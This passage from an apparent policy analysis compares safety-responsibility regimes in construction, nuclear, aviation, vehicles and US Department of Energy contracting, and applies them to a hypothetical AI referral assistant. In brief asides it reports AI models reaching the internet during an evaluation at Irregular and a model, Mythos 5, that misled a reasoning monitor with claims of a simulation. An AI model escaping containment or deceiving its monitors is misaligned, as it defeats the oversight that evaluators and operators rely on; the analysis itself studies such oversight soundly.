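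Under CoSAI's framework, C is accountable for the computing infrastructure, and the model-serving provider must protect the integrity of the model while it runs. C could honestly report that the model file is intact even after the inference software changes. CoSAI warns that healthcare organisations cannot tell who validates changes to a model unless responsibilities are clearly assigned, but the hospital would first have to decide that new inference software counts as a change to the model. The hospital's safety officer could reassess the risk under DCB0160 if C told the hospital about the new software.

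ISO 26262 would probably do better, because Part 8 has a separate clause on managing changes. Somebody must request a change, and others must analyse and evaluate it before anyone carries it out and documents it. With a similar rule in the hospital's agreement, C would have to announce the new software, and B or the hospital could ask how it affects the scores.

One more row could require C to run a fixed set of 500 old letters through both the old and new set-ups before it changes anything between the letter and the score, and to send B every letter that crosses the two-week line. C can do this automatically, without any medical knowledge. The row must cover all changes, because C cannot judge which ones matter to patients. It also needs an exception that lets C make urgent security repairs first and run the comparison within a day or so.

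The new row would not cover every unexpected change. If family doctors start writing their letters with an AI tool, the wording may shift enough to affect the rankings even though no party to the agreement has changed the system, and E would have to notice this.

### Matching duties to knowledge

The best argument for dividing duties is that it can put each task with the people who know most about it. Under the rule in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), an organisation should take on the risk tasks for which it has, or could develop, enough information or capability to act constructively. It should also take on those for which it has substantially more information or capability than others in the chain. By this rule, B tests its own fine-tuning and the hospital decides how staff use the ranking,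 because each knows more about its own task than an outsider in charge of both would.

The software change shows the limit of the rule. C knew about the change but nothing about its medical effect, which B and the hospital could have recognised if they had known about it. Barrett and colleagues partly allow for this by including capability that an organisation could develop. C could learn to run a comparison on 500 letters, but somebody would still have to think of asking it to.

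There is little evidence that these agreements prevent accidents. Frese and colleagues report that their version, which adds a shared list of documents and a sheet for tracking progress, worked in pilot projects on driver assistance and chassis electronics, but they give no measurements. NHS England credits its standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, also without figures. Frese and colleagues make a plausible case for a smaller benefit, which is that their documents recorded things people had previously kept in their heads, such as which of the carmaker's deadlines depended on a supplier's paperwork.

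### New hazards, weak bargainers and the whole system

An agreement covers only the hazards its drafters thought of. CoSAI expects to revise its framework as systems change, and advises organisations to rehearse incidents with their suppliers and meet quarterly with the parties involved. It also wants operators to review the autonomy level of their more independent agents every quarter. These practices would help with slow changes, but the faster inference software could cause harm between two meetings.

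Car suppliers also face this problem. LHP's *The Development Interface Agreement playbook* lists the four most common reasons that these agreements fail an audit, including a missing or broken update mechanism and unannounced handovers of tools and data. The second is close to what C did. LHP is an engineering firm writing for potential customers, so its list is a practitioner's impression. Elektrobit's *The road to reliable collaboration* adds that car software now changes continuously, whereas the traditional agreement dates from a time when one organisation could control a system throughout its life. Elektrobit, which supplies such software, concludes that safety cannot be outsourced and that every unit whose work affects safety must own its safety processes. That is sound advice for C, but C cannot use it to work out which letters matter.

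Bargaining power is a harder problem, because a table of duties works only as far as the weaker party can insist on it. A carmaker can make a supplier's safety record a condition of the order, and ISO requires it to evaluate a supplier's capability when choosing one. A hospital that buys from a large cloud company will often have to accept standard terms. In Pa's account for ISACA, duties pass from the model builder through the platform to the customer, and the builder's terms often disclaim any warranty of accurate output. In the car industry, safety requirements pass from the customer to its suppliers instead.

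CoSAI's plan has the operator negotiate responsibilities with vendors during a 30-day assessment, then update its vendor contracts the following month. That seems optimistic for one hospital negotiating with C's lawyers, and in the open-weight version the hospital has no contract with A to update. The NHS relies more on law. A hospital of any size already has a right to the manufacturer's safety case report, and the new powers could bind IT suppliers directly. The EU's AI Act also requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers. Rules like these give small operators protections they could not have negotiated themselves.

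The remaining weakness is that every row in the table can have an owner while no one is responsible for the system as a whole. In the example, each organisation did what the table required, and patients still waited longer. The engineers describe safety as a property of the whole system, which makes this outcome likely, because fulfilling each separate duty does not guarantee safety.

CoSAI warns that handovers fail when nobody can see across all the layers. It proposes that the operator's governance staff assign accountability for every layer and plan for incidents, with a committee that has a lead for each layer. But the committee belongs to the operator, and its lead for the model layer is the operator's own vendor manager. A therefore need not send anyone, and a vendor manager is unlikely to know that a rounding change can reorder a list of patients. Frese and colleagues can rely on a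 stronger arrangement because the carmaker is responsible for the complete system, employs engineers who understand the parts, and can reject a supplier's work before the car goes on sale.

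## Putting one organisation in charge

A carmaker that can reject a supplier's brakes already has much of the power of a controlling party. Some laws deliberately create such a party. They do so for British building sites, shared American workplaces and nuclear plants, and soon will for self-driving vehicles in Britain. The laws differ in how an organisation gets the role and how much power it then has.

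### The principal contractor and the principal designer

On a building site, scaffolders, electricians and roofers from different firms work above and beside one another. Under *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, which apply in Great Britain, the client (whoever the project is for) must put two parties in charge of safety if it is reasonably foreseeable that more than one contractor will work on the project. The client must appoint both in writing before construction begins. The principal designer must be a designer who controls the pre-construction phase, when design and preparation take place. The principal contractor is in charge during construction.

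The principal designer must identify foreseeable risks, remove or control them as far as is reasonably practicable, and make sure that the other designers carry out their duties. It passes what it learns to the principal contractor, which draws up a plan containing the site rules, organises cooperation between the contractors and keeps unauthorised people off the site. Every other contractor must follow directions from either of them. The principal contractor has no separate power to halt work, but it can presumably do so by giving a direction.

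A business that appoints nobody must carry out the missing party's duties itself. For example, a company that commissions an office extension without naming a principal contractor must write the plan and coordinate the builders, even if it does not know how. If a householder appoints nobody, the designer who controls the pre-construction phase instead becomes the principal designer, and the contractor who controls the construction phase becomes the principal contractor. Both rules ensure that somebody holds each role. Under a rule for AI like the one for businesses, the hospital with the referral assistant would be the controlling party if it bought the work of A, B, C and E without naming anyone.

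The role has limits, since each contractor must still plan, manage and monitor its own work, and the client must take reasonable steps to ensure that both appointees do their jobs. Control also passes from the principal designer to the principal contractor partway through the project. This handover is an interface, a point where one party's work depends on what another has done, so the regulations require the two to share information throughout. The principal designer also keeps a health and safety file for whoever works on the building later. If its appointment ends before the project does, it must give the file to the principal contractor, who passes it to the client at the end.

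Clients who share a project can agree in writing that one of them will count as the client, although each must still hand over any relevant information it has. This arrangement would suit a group of hospitals that jointly buys an AI assistant.

### The controlling employer

When OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, inspects a site, it works out which employer was in charge, and nobody has to appoint a controlling employer. Under OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), inspectors may cite the employer that created a hazard on a shared site, the one whose staff it endangered, the one responsible for correcting it, and the controlling employer. The controlling employer has general supervisory authority over the site, including the power to correct violations or make others correct them. That power can come from a contract or from what the employer does in practice.

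In one OSHA example, a subcontractor asks a construction manager for permission to start later, after another firm has installed guardrails. The manager's contract states that it has no right to enforce safety, but the manager sets the schedule, so its answer determines whether the subcontractor's workers risk falling. OSHA therefore treats the manager as a controlling employer. A firm that only makes payments and reports subcontractors' safety breaches to the owner does not control the site, and neither does an architect who points out hazards but cannot make anyone fix them.

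In the hospital example, E resembles the firm that only reports. C may resemble the construction manager, since it decides when a new version goes live, even if its contract disclaims responsibility for medical quality.

A controlling employer must take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, but this duty is less extensive than the one it owes its own staff. It need not inspect as often as the firms it hires do, or know their trades as well. How often it should inspect depends on the size of the project, how quickly the hazards change, and the other firm's safety record. OSHA describes a factory that inspected its sandblasting contractor every week, read the contractor's own inspection reports and had known the contractor for years. The contractor's respirators developed faults two days before the next inspection, and the contractor told nobody. OSHA would not cite the factory,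 but it would cite a general contractor that kept finding painters without fall protection and pointed this out every time without taking further action.

In another example, an electrician leaves an outlet ungrounded. The general contractor knows the electrician is competent, asks whether the equipment is safe and accepts the assurance that it is. OSHA would not cite the general contractor, but the outlet is still ungrounded. Similarly, if Anthropic had asked whether Irregular's network was closed and had good grounds to trust the answer, it might have met a standard of reasonable care, but its models could still have reached the internet. That standard is better suited to deciding whom to penalise than to making sure someone finds the fault.

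The policy's limits are also disputed. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears challenges to OSHA's citations, has found that a citation should be thrown out because the general contractor did not know about the violation. OSHA continues to cite general contractors in such cases.

### The nuclear licensee

Nuclear law places the heaviest responsibility on one organisation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires member countries to ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for a nuclear installation's safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) adds that the licensee cannot delegate this responsibility. The responsible organisation is easy to identify because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. Britain's Nuclear Installations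 Act 1965 allows only a corporate body to hold a licence and bars it from transferring the licence to another company.

The licensee may still hire others for almost any task. American rules, for example, let it hire contractors to run its quality assurance programme, but it remains responsible for the programme. To make that responsibility real, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects each licensee to be an "intelligent customer", employing people who understand a contractor's work well enough to specify, judge and reject it. This is much stricter than OSHA's standard, which lets a controlling employer know less than the firms it hires. Under the British standard, the hospital would need someone on staff who could ask C how its new inference software rounds numbers and understand the answer.

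The regulator attaches conditions to the licence and can order a shutdown, so the licensee cannot decide alone how much safety is enough. One organisation can also have control within another's area of responsibility. During building work on a nuclear site, for example, a principal contractor may direct the builders while the licensee remains responsible for nuclear safety around them.

Aviation applies a similar principle to the lead firm that assembles an aircraft or runs an airline. The US National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) concludes that such a firm can outsource parts and labour but not the safety risk they bring.

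### The authorised self-driving entity

The cameras, computer, driving software and body of a self-driving car may come from four different companies. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires one organisation, the authorised self-driving entity, to answer for the whole car. The transport minister may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it, in the places and conditions that the authorisation specifies. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass this test, and must be reputable, financially sound and competent. Every authorised vehicle must have such an entity at all times, and a public register will name it. *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the entity may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership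 between them.

According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the entity is legally responsible for the way the vehicle drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from driving offences arising from the way the vehicle drives, and the entity faces civil sanctions instead. Much of the driver's responsibility therefore moves to the entity, whereas in construction, contractors keep their own duties under the principal contractor.

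The minister has the formal power to suspend an authorisation over a breached requirement, a traffic offence by the vehicle, or a vehicle that no longer passes the test in all the authorised conditions. The minister can also suspend on suspicion while investigating. A suspension takes effect when the minister notifies the entity, and the explanatory notes suggest that someone might then switch the feature off remotely so that nobody uses it unknowingly. The entity has no comparable statutory power over its suppliers, so if it needs a camera maker to report changes, it has to get that into the contract.

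If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, the journey also needs a licensed operator. The operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, while the entity remains responsible for the vehicle's ability to drive. One company may hold both roles, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), and the government has promised to design an integrated scheme.

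Most of this is not yet in force. The official text, up to date to 11 June 2026, marks all of Part 1 of the Act, which creates the entity, as prospective. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. In October 2026 the department still had to analyse the responses to its consultation on that statement, and a further consultation on the wider rules was due around the turn of the year, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a post by the technology trade body techUK.

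Other parts of the Act have started. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services to 15 May 2026. Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles follow on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). The government aims to implement the full framework in 2027 (Mondaq, *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*).

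London has had self-driving taxis since 3 September 2026, when Uber and the software company Wayve began a service there, but the taxis carry safety drivers. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) reports that fully autonomous vehicles are not available on British roads. No company has yet had to act as an authorised self-driving entity, so the Act is evidence of how lawmakers think one should work, but not of whether one works in practice.

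### Coordinators, approvers and controllers

A title does not guarantee control. To judge how much control an organisation has, it helps to ask whether it sees the whole system, can impose requirements on the others, can stop work, and remains answerable after it delegates.

A coordinator may be able to see all of the work without having the authority to direct any of it. In 2015, Britain moved away from this arrangement for the design stage of building projects by replacing the safety coordinator with a principal designer. The explanatory note to *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* describes the new role as more central, because the principal designer must be a designer with control over that stage.

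An approver can set requirements and refuse or withdraw permission, based on what others show it. It does not run the system or take over responsibility for it. The transport minister will be an approver under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and the Vehicle Certification Agency will do the assessments. A controller passes all four tests, at least for the part of the work it controls.

| Party | Sees the whole | Imposes requirements | Stops work | Answerable after delegating |
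|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's pre-2015 coordinator | Design stage | No | No | For coordination only |
| Transport minister, self-driving vehicles | What applicants and investigations reveal | Yes | Yes, by suspension | For its own decisions, not for the driving |
| Principal contractor | Construction phase | Yes, by directions | Probably, by directions | Yes, alongside each contractor |
| OSHA's controlling employer | The site, at intervals | Yes | Usually, through contracts | Only for reasonable care |
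| Nuclear licensee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Authorised self-driving entity | The vehicle, through suppliers' information | Only through contracts | Depends on the technology | Yes, for the vehicle's driving |

The tests also explain why Anthropic's strong position did not prevent the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic could impose requirements and stop work, but it could not see how Irregular had configured the network, so it had no reason to use those powers.

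In the referral example, no organisation passes all four tests at the start. C can stop the model but doesn't see the patients. The hospital has no view of the inference software and can demand only what its contracts allow. It could come much closer to passing by negotiating for advance notice of every change, access to B's test results and the right to order a shutdown within an hour. It would also need someone who understood the notices and test results.

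### The premise that serious hazards arise at interfaces

One reason to put a single authority in charge is that failures at more than one organisation can contribute to the same accident. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire shortly after take-off and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. According to the National Academies committee, the maintenance contractor SabreTech had delivered 144 expired oxygen generators to the airline without the caps that should have covered their firing pins, and had labelled them in a way that led ValuJet's workers to think they were empty. The generators went off in the hold. Investigators blamed both SabreTech's actions and ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractor.

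The committee's more recent example is the failure of a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, on a Boeing 737 Max 9. Some fuselage sections arrived damaged from a supplier. Workers had to remove critical bolts to reach the damage, and the knowledge that someone had to put them back was lost between the supplier and Boeing. As at Irregular, each side had part of the information that would have prevented the failure.

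These cases show that interface hazards can be deadly, but not how common they are, because writers on shared safety choose accidents that cross company boundaries. Other serious hazards, such as Mythos 5's recklessness, are within one company's product. A controlling party at an evaluator or a hospital would be unlikely to find such a fault by monitoring the boundaries between companies.

So the premise justifies assigning somebody to watch the interfaces, but not taking model testing away from the company that trained the model.

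### The premise that only a party with a full view can find them

C's new inference software did harm because nobody who knew about the change also knew what it meant for patients. The National Academies committee similarly thinks regulators cannot ensure safety by overseeing each company separately. It wants the lead firm to manage safety across all its suppliers, and the regulator to check that the firm does so.

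Putting one organisation in charge does not solve the problem of scattered knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe. Naming the hospital as controlling party would not give it A's training data or the internal tests the model failed. Some of the relevant knowledge may not exist anywhere, since Anthropic itself had to revise its explanation of what its models had done.

Knowledge can also be lost over time. The aviation committee notes that airlines sometimes fly aircraft whose manufacturer no longer exists. It recommends that each organisation record, while it still can, the information that later users will need to manage safety. The same problem arises if A stops maintaining an open-weight model that the hospital still uses. A controlling party that takes over late has only the information that earlier organisations recorded.

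But finding an interface hazard doesn't always require a full view. C could have caught its own rounding problem with the comparison on old letters if anyone had ordered it. A single authority is therefore easier to justify as a party that can work out which comparisons to run, and order them, than as one that knows everything.

### The premise that divided accountability weakens care

People may check less carefully when they believe someone else is checking too. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied this idea to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan warned that extra guards could make a plant less secure. A new guard might help a thief. Guards might each do less because they expect the others to cover for them. Managers who feel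 safer might take more risks.

Managers took that last kind of risk before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold weather would stop the seals from working. The company's managers still recommended a launch. Among their reasons, they wrote that they expected the second seal to settle into place if the first did not, but both failed.

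However, a second checker can catch faults that the first one misses. Suppose that one careful checker misses 10% of faults. Two careful checkers who work independently will both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30%, together they still miss only 9%, slightly fewer than one careful checker. If each misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful checker. The break-even point is about 32% (the square root of 0.1), so neglect has to roughly triple each checker's miss rate before it cancels the benefit of the second check.

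That calculation assumes that the two checkers make independent errors, which is often untrue. If 5% of faults look harmless to both because they use the same misleading evidence, the pair will miss at least 5% of faults, however careful each checker is. A second monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would probably have made many of the same mistakes as the one that believed its claims of a simulation.

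Sagan's point about the insider also applies to AI testing. Anthropic hired Irregular as an extra check, and that check gave the models a route to the internet. Each additional evaluator that runs a model with reduced safeguards is another place where someone can leave a connection open.

If one organisation has sole authority over safety, there may be nobody to correct its mistakes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) held the licence for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and had full responsibility for its safety. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for about 6 metres. TEPCO had the power to raise the defences but asked for further study instead. It gave the figure to its regulator only four days before the earthquake of March 2011, which sent a wave of similar height over the plant.

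This is a good reason to keep an approver outside the controlling party, as nuclear and vehicle law do, and to make sure the approver sees unwelcome results early. It is a weaker objection to having a controlling party at all. The hospital could take charge of the assistant and still order two checks, one by B before each release and one by E afterwards. It could give each check a named owner and withhold B's results from E until E had finished, which would keep the checks more independent. Sagan's argument bears on how such checks are designed, and a party with authority over both checkers can do that.

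### The premise that one party can have enough information and power

Building law offers a precedent for putting one organisation in charge, though it deals with one project on one site. The client must give every designer and contractor the safety information it has or can reasonably obtain, contractors must follow the principal contractor's directions, and people must report dangers to whoever controls their work. A hospital does not choose A in the sense that a client chooses its contractors, and in the open-weight version A may never learn that the hospital exists.

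Even if A is willing to cooperate, it has many customers. Suppose 3,000 organisations use its model, each with its own controlling party, and each asks for 10 hours of A's time whenever A releases a new version, which happens four times a year. That is 120,000 hours a year, or the work of about 70 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but it could not obey 3,000 controlling parties at once. One hospital might want to keep the old version because its nurses have learned to spot that version's mistakes, while a bank wants A to withdraw the same version because it leaks customer data.

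If A were the controlling party for every deployment, its specialists would have to understand hospital referrals, banking rules and whatever else the customers do. Sending a specialist to each organisation for one day a month would take 36,000 working days a year, or about 160 people. A would probably settle for standard questionnaires, which would show it far less than the whole system. It also could not oversee customers who had downloaded the weights, because it would have no list of them.

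Reed and colleagues object to placing the entire regulatory burden on one party because that would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They also cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where the same organisation has both knowledge and the ability to control. A party put in charge without preparation would lack both.

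Responsibility for safety could be divided by scale, as in Britain's vehicle law. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so a single entity answers for how thousands of identical cars drive, while a licensed operator deals with what happens on particular journeys. For AI, A would answer for the model wherever it runs, and each hospital or bank would hold safety authority over its own deployment.

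But the approach works because the cars are alike. The Act requires each type to be described so that the minister's assessment applies equally to every vehicle in it. B's fine-tuning breaks that condition, because the model in the hospital is no longer the model A tested. Somebody, most obviously B, would have to answer for the altered version. Three organisations would then each be in charge of something different. Only the hospital would have authority over the combination, and to exercise it, the hospital would need rights against B and C, secured in contracts or by law.

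### Accident rates on sites with several contractors

The evidence that putting one organisation in charge reduces accidents is thin. Most of it comes from construction and chemical plants, and hardly any of it isolates that effect.

*Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers* (van der Molen, Basnet and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review, included 17 studies. Fourteen followed injury rates over time, before and after a change, and three compared groups that did and did not receive an intervention. Nine of the 17 examined new or changed safety regulations. Their combined estimate for the initial effect of regulation was a small reduction in injuries (effect size −0.33), but the 95% confidence interval, from −2.08 to 1.41, is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or harm. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality, and the regulations covered many things besides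 who was in charge.

British death counts are no more conclusive. About 80 construction workers a year were dying in 1995, when the country's first construction regulations with a principal contractor took effect. The annual figure was 105 in 2000/01, 35 in 2014/15, just before the current regulations began, and 51 in 2023/24. The amount of building work, the equipment and the enforcement of other laws also changed over those years, so these totals can't show the effect of the principal contractor or the newer principal designer.

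Comparing individual sites is hard because deaths are rare. At the recent British rate of about 2 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, a site with 500 workers would average one death a century. Researchers therefore have to use lesser injuries, which firms count less reliably, so a well-run site that encourages reporting may look more dangerous than a careless one.

Some differences in injury rates also persist under shared project management. In a 2003 study of the bridge and tunnel built between Denmark and Sweden in the 1990s, Spangenberg, Baarts and colleagues found that Danish workers had about four times the Swedes' rate of injuries that led to time off work. Differences in sick pay may explain part of the gap, since these figures count only injuries that kept people at home, and differences in training probably explain some of it too.

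The study closest to this question comes from American petrochemical plants, whose heavy use of contract workers drew attention after a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995), the economist James Rebitzer used surveys of contract workers and the plants' own employees. He found that contract workers had more accidents, and that supervision and training appeared to prevent accidents more effectively when the host plant provided them than when the contractors did.

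That is modest support for putting the organisation that knows the whole site in charge. Workers were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of supervision, and plants that chose to supervise contract workers may have been more careful in other ways. Rebitzer also found a reason many plants left supervision to contractors. A plant that supervised contract workers closely risked having the law treat it as their employer, with the liability that follows. OSHA's policy now makes this liability harder to avoid by treating firms as controlling employers when they direct the work, whatever their contracts state. A firm that actually leaves its contractors alone, and only reports what it sees, can still avoid being treated as one.

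## Integrated safety management across contractors

The US Department of Energy owns the laboratories and plants that develop and make the country's nuclear weapons, but companies and universities run them under contract. Each site's main contractor hires subcontractors, who may hire others. The department accepts responsibility for safety on its sites and uses contracts to pass specific duties to contractors and their subcontractors, whereas many petrochemical plants limited their involvement with contract workers to avoid liability. The department's framework, integrated safety management, makes hazard analysis and control part of planning every job.

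### The problem behind Recommendation 95-2

Different laws and agencies protected the public, the workers and the environment around these sites. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told contractors in a speech that they had to combine these protections at the workplace.

Suppose a crew has to cut a contaminated pipe out of an old plutonium building. A radiation specialist might require a plastic tent around the pipe to contain the dust. A fire specialist, working from other rules, might allow a cutting torch. Each decision is sensible alone, but together they would have the crew using a torch inside a plastic tent, which could catch fire.

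The board is an independent federal agency that reviews safety at the department's defence nuclear sites. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. In 1990 it recommended that the department work out which standards applied to each facility, whether those standards were adequate, and how far the facilities met them. The department accepted the recommendation that June but did not produce a plan the board found acceptable until November 1994. In the meantime, contractors had to justify in writing every requirement they considered irrelevant to their work. The board later heard that this had taken more effort than it was worth.

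Recommendation 95-2 replaced this approach in October 1995. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Management* (1995), the department should build the necessary controls into the planning and execution of every major nuclear defence activity involving hazardous materials. Each operation with substantial hazards would have a safety management plan, with more detail for riskier work. The contractor would draft the plan, the department would assess it, and the contract would require compliance. The board doubted that the department had enough people qualified to assess the plans, and told it to acquire them.

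Board member Joseph DiNunno explained in *Integrated Safety Management* (1997) that the main aim had been to bring the department's many safety directives together. The department sent the board its implementation plan in April 1996 and adopted its first policy on the subject that October.

### The five functions

The Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), which replaced the 1996 version, sets out five functions that organisations repeat in a cycle. The department expects more rigour for more dangerous work, so replacing a light bulb in an office needs far less analysis than cutting the pipe.

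The cycle starts with defining the work. Managers turn a general aim into tasks, rank them, and provide people and money. For the pipe, they would record which section to remove, who will cut it, and whether the ventilation stays on.

The planners then identify the hazards and sort them by type and severity. The pipe could release radioactive dust, the torch could start a fire, and another contractor's crew could be working on the floor below.

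Next they develop controls. They agree which standards apply and set the safety envelope, the limits within which the work counts as safe. If the same people look at the dust and the fire together, they should notice the problem with the tent and might replace the torch with a mechanical cutter.

Once somebody has confirmed that everything is ready, the crew performs the work within the controls. If the crew finds liquid in a pipe that the plan described as empty, the job is no longer the one that the planners analysed, so it should go back to them.

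Finally, the organisations collect feedback on whether the controls worked and use it to plan better. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), an order reissued that August, sets up a department-wide programme for sharing such lessons between sites.

### Line management and lines of authority

The policy adds seven guiding principles:

- line managers are directly responsible for safety
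- lines of authority and responsibility are clear at every level of the department and its contractors
- people have the skills that their responsibilities require
- managers balance safety, production and other priorities when they allocate resources
- the parties evaluate the hazards and agree on safety standards before work starts
- controls fit the particular work and its hazards
- the parties agree on the conditions for starting and running an operation

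Line managers direct the work, and safety specialists advise them. A specialist can warn that the torch is dangerous, but the line manager decides whether the crew gets another week to find a mechanical cutter. If the specialists were responsible for safety, the manager could focus on the deadline and leave the risk of fire to them.

Clear authority matters most where two organisations' work meets. The pipe crew and the crew below need to agree on who can order the crew below to leave. The policy also calls for employees to be able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, because the person who notices the liquid in the pipe often has the least authority.

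### The contract clause

A policy binds the department's own staff. To bind contractors, the department puts a standard clause, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), into its contracts. The clause appears in federal procurement rules as 48 CFR 970.5223-1.

The clause turns the principles and functions into contractual duties. The contractor must submit a written description of its safety management system to the department for approval, explaining how it will carry out all five functions. Every year it must also submit updated safety targets for approval and identify the money to meet them. The system must be part of the contractor's ordinary planning and budgeting, which makes it harder to approve a job first and look for safety money later. Review teams verify that the contractor follows the description.

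The main contractor remains responsible for meeting the safety requirements "regardless of the performer of the work". It must pass those requirements on to subcontractors at any level, to the extent needed for compliance. A subcontract for complex or hazardous work on a department site must contain substantially the same clause, including the right to stop work. The main contractor can excuse a subcontractor from submitting its own safety management system, depending on the complexity and hazards of the work.

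For the pipe, the department would hold the main contractor to the clause, the main contractor would hold the cutting firm to it, and the cutting firm would pass the relevant requirements to whoever puts up its scaffolding. Under the clause, line management includes subcontractors' supervisors, so the cutting firm's foreman is directly responsible too. The main contractor cannot defend itself by showing that the cutting firm signed the clause.

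A contractor that causes imminent danger may receive a stop-work order, and the clause gives it no extra time or money for the delay. This gives the contractor a reason to prevent danger, but also a reason to keep quiet about problems.

### Contractors with no contract between them

Flow-down clauses require a contractor to impose its own safety duties on its subcontractors. They apply only from a customer to its suppliers, so two companies that the department hires separately may share a building without contractual duties to each other.

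Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 851.11, *Development and approval of worker safety and health program* (eCFR, as of 6 August 2026), each contractor must maintain a safety programme for the workplaces it is responsible for. Contractors that share responsibility for workplaces must also coordinate so that roles, responsibilities and procedures are clear. Nobody may work at a covered workplace without an approved programme.

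In 2002, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to write worker safety and health regulations for its contractors. The first draft would have let contractors follow either requirements based on an existing order or a tailored set that the department had approved. The department suspended work on the draft in February 2004 after learning of the safety board's concerns. Its *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2005) then proposed minimum requirements for every contractor, with a formal process for exemptions. Coordination was meant to make the programmes at a site integrated and consistent. Contractors that broke the rules would face fines or reduced payments, but not both for the same violation.

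The regulation has two weak points. If the department neither approves nor rejects a programme within 90 days, the programme counts as approved, even if nobody has read it. The regulation also requires contractors to coordinate without putting any of them in charge. If the pipe crew and the crew below cannot agree on who moves, they would presumably have to ask the department's local office, which approves both programmes.

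### Why responsibility stays at the top

The US Department of Energy delegates most of the work and many of the decisions, but its policy places ultimate responsibility for safety on its line management. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) repeats the board's 2004 principle that whoever delegates responsibility for safety still keeps it. Contractors answer to the department, which answers to the President, Congress and the public.

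This arrangement makes sense because the department keeps powers that no contractor has. It chooses the mission, sets the requirements, approves the safety analyses and controls most of the money. The board cited an internal report finding that overdue maintenance at the department's working facilities had grown by 25% between 2013 and 2017, to $5.9 billion. A contractor can warn that a ventilation system is wearing out, but it usually cannot pay for a new one. If delegation removed the department's responsibility, the department would have less reason to act on such a warning.

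When several levels share responsibility, each could come to rely on the others, as Sagan warned about guards. The framework reduces this risk by giving each level different work. The foreman keeps the crew within the controls, the main contractor checks the foreman's plan, and the department judges the main contractor's system.

### The requirement in 2026

The core of the framework survived the department's cuts to its safety rules in 2025 and 2026. In February, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026) still listed the policy, the guide, and the order that applies the framework to the department itself. After changes that took effect on 18 August 2026, that order also remained in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives that bind the contractor running a physics laboratory near Chicago.

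The biggest revision came five days earlier. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the Department of Energy revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in the laboratory's contract. Berkeley Lab told its staff that the changes did not weaken the commitment to integrated safety management. The department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) described the old requirements as outdated and duplicative, and cited more than three decades of outside reviews that criticised their complexity.

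The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule from May, also set expiry dates for many of the department's regulations, but not for Part 851. The rule was to take effect in July unless it drew significant objections before then. The department deliberately excluded its main nuclear safety regulations because the government's promise to cover contractors' liability for nuclear accidents depends on them.

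Some of the oversight around the framework has been removed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, used to review its own oversight of nuclear safety every two years. In December 2025 it cancelled the two directives on these reviews. The order on oversight was removed from Fermilab's contract in August 2025. The order on differing professional opinions, which sets out a formal way for technical staff to dispute a safety decision, was removed a year later, but the order on employee concerns remains.

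The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told the energy secretary in its *Annual Directives Letter* (17 March 2026) that it could not plan its reviews for the year because the department had apparently changed how it manages and announces revisions. The board asked for a briefing within 30 days.

The department is also changing what counts as safe enough. E&E News' *DOE kills radiation safety standard* reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, decided to drop the principle of keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which is part of the 2011 policy. Critics in the nuclear and health fields consider the principle burdensome and without real safety benefits.

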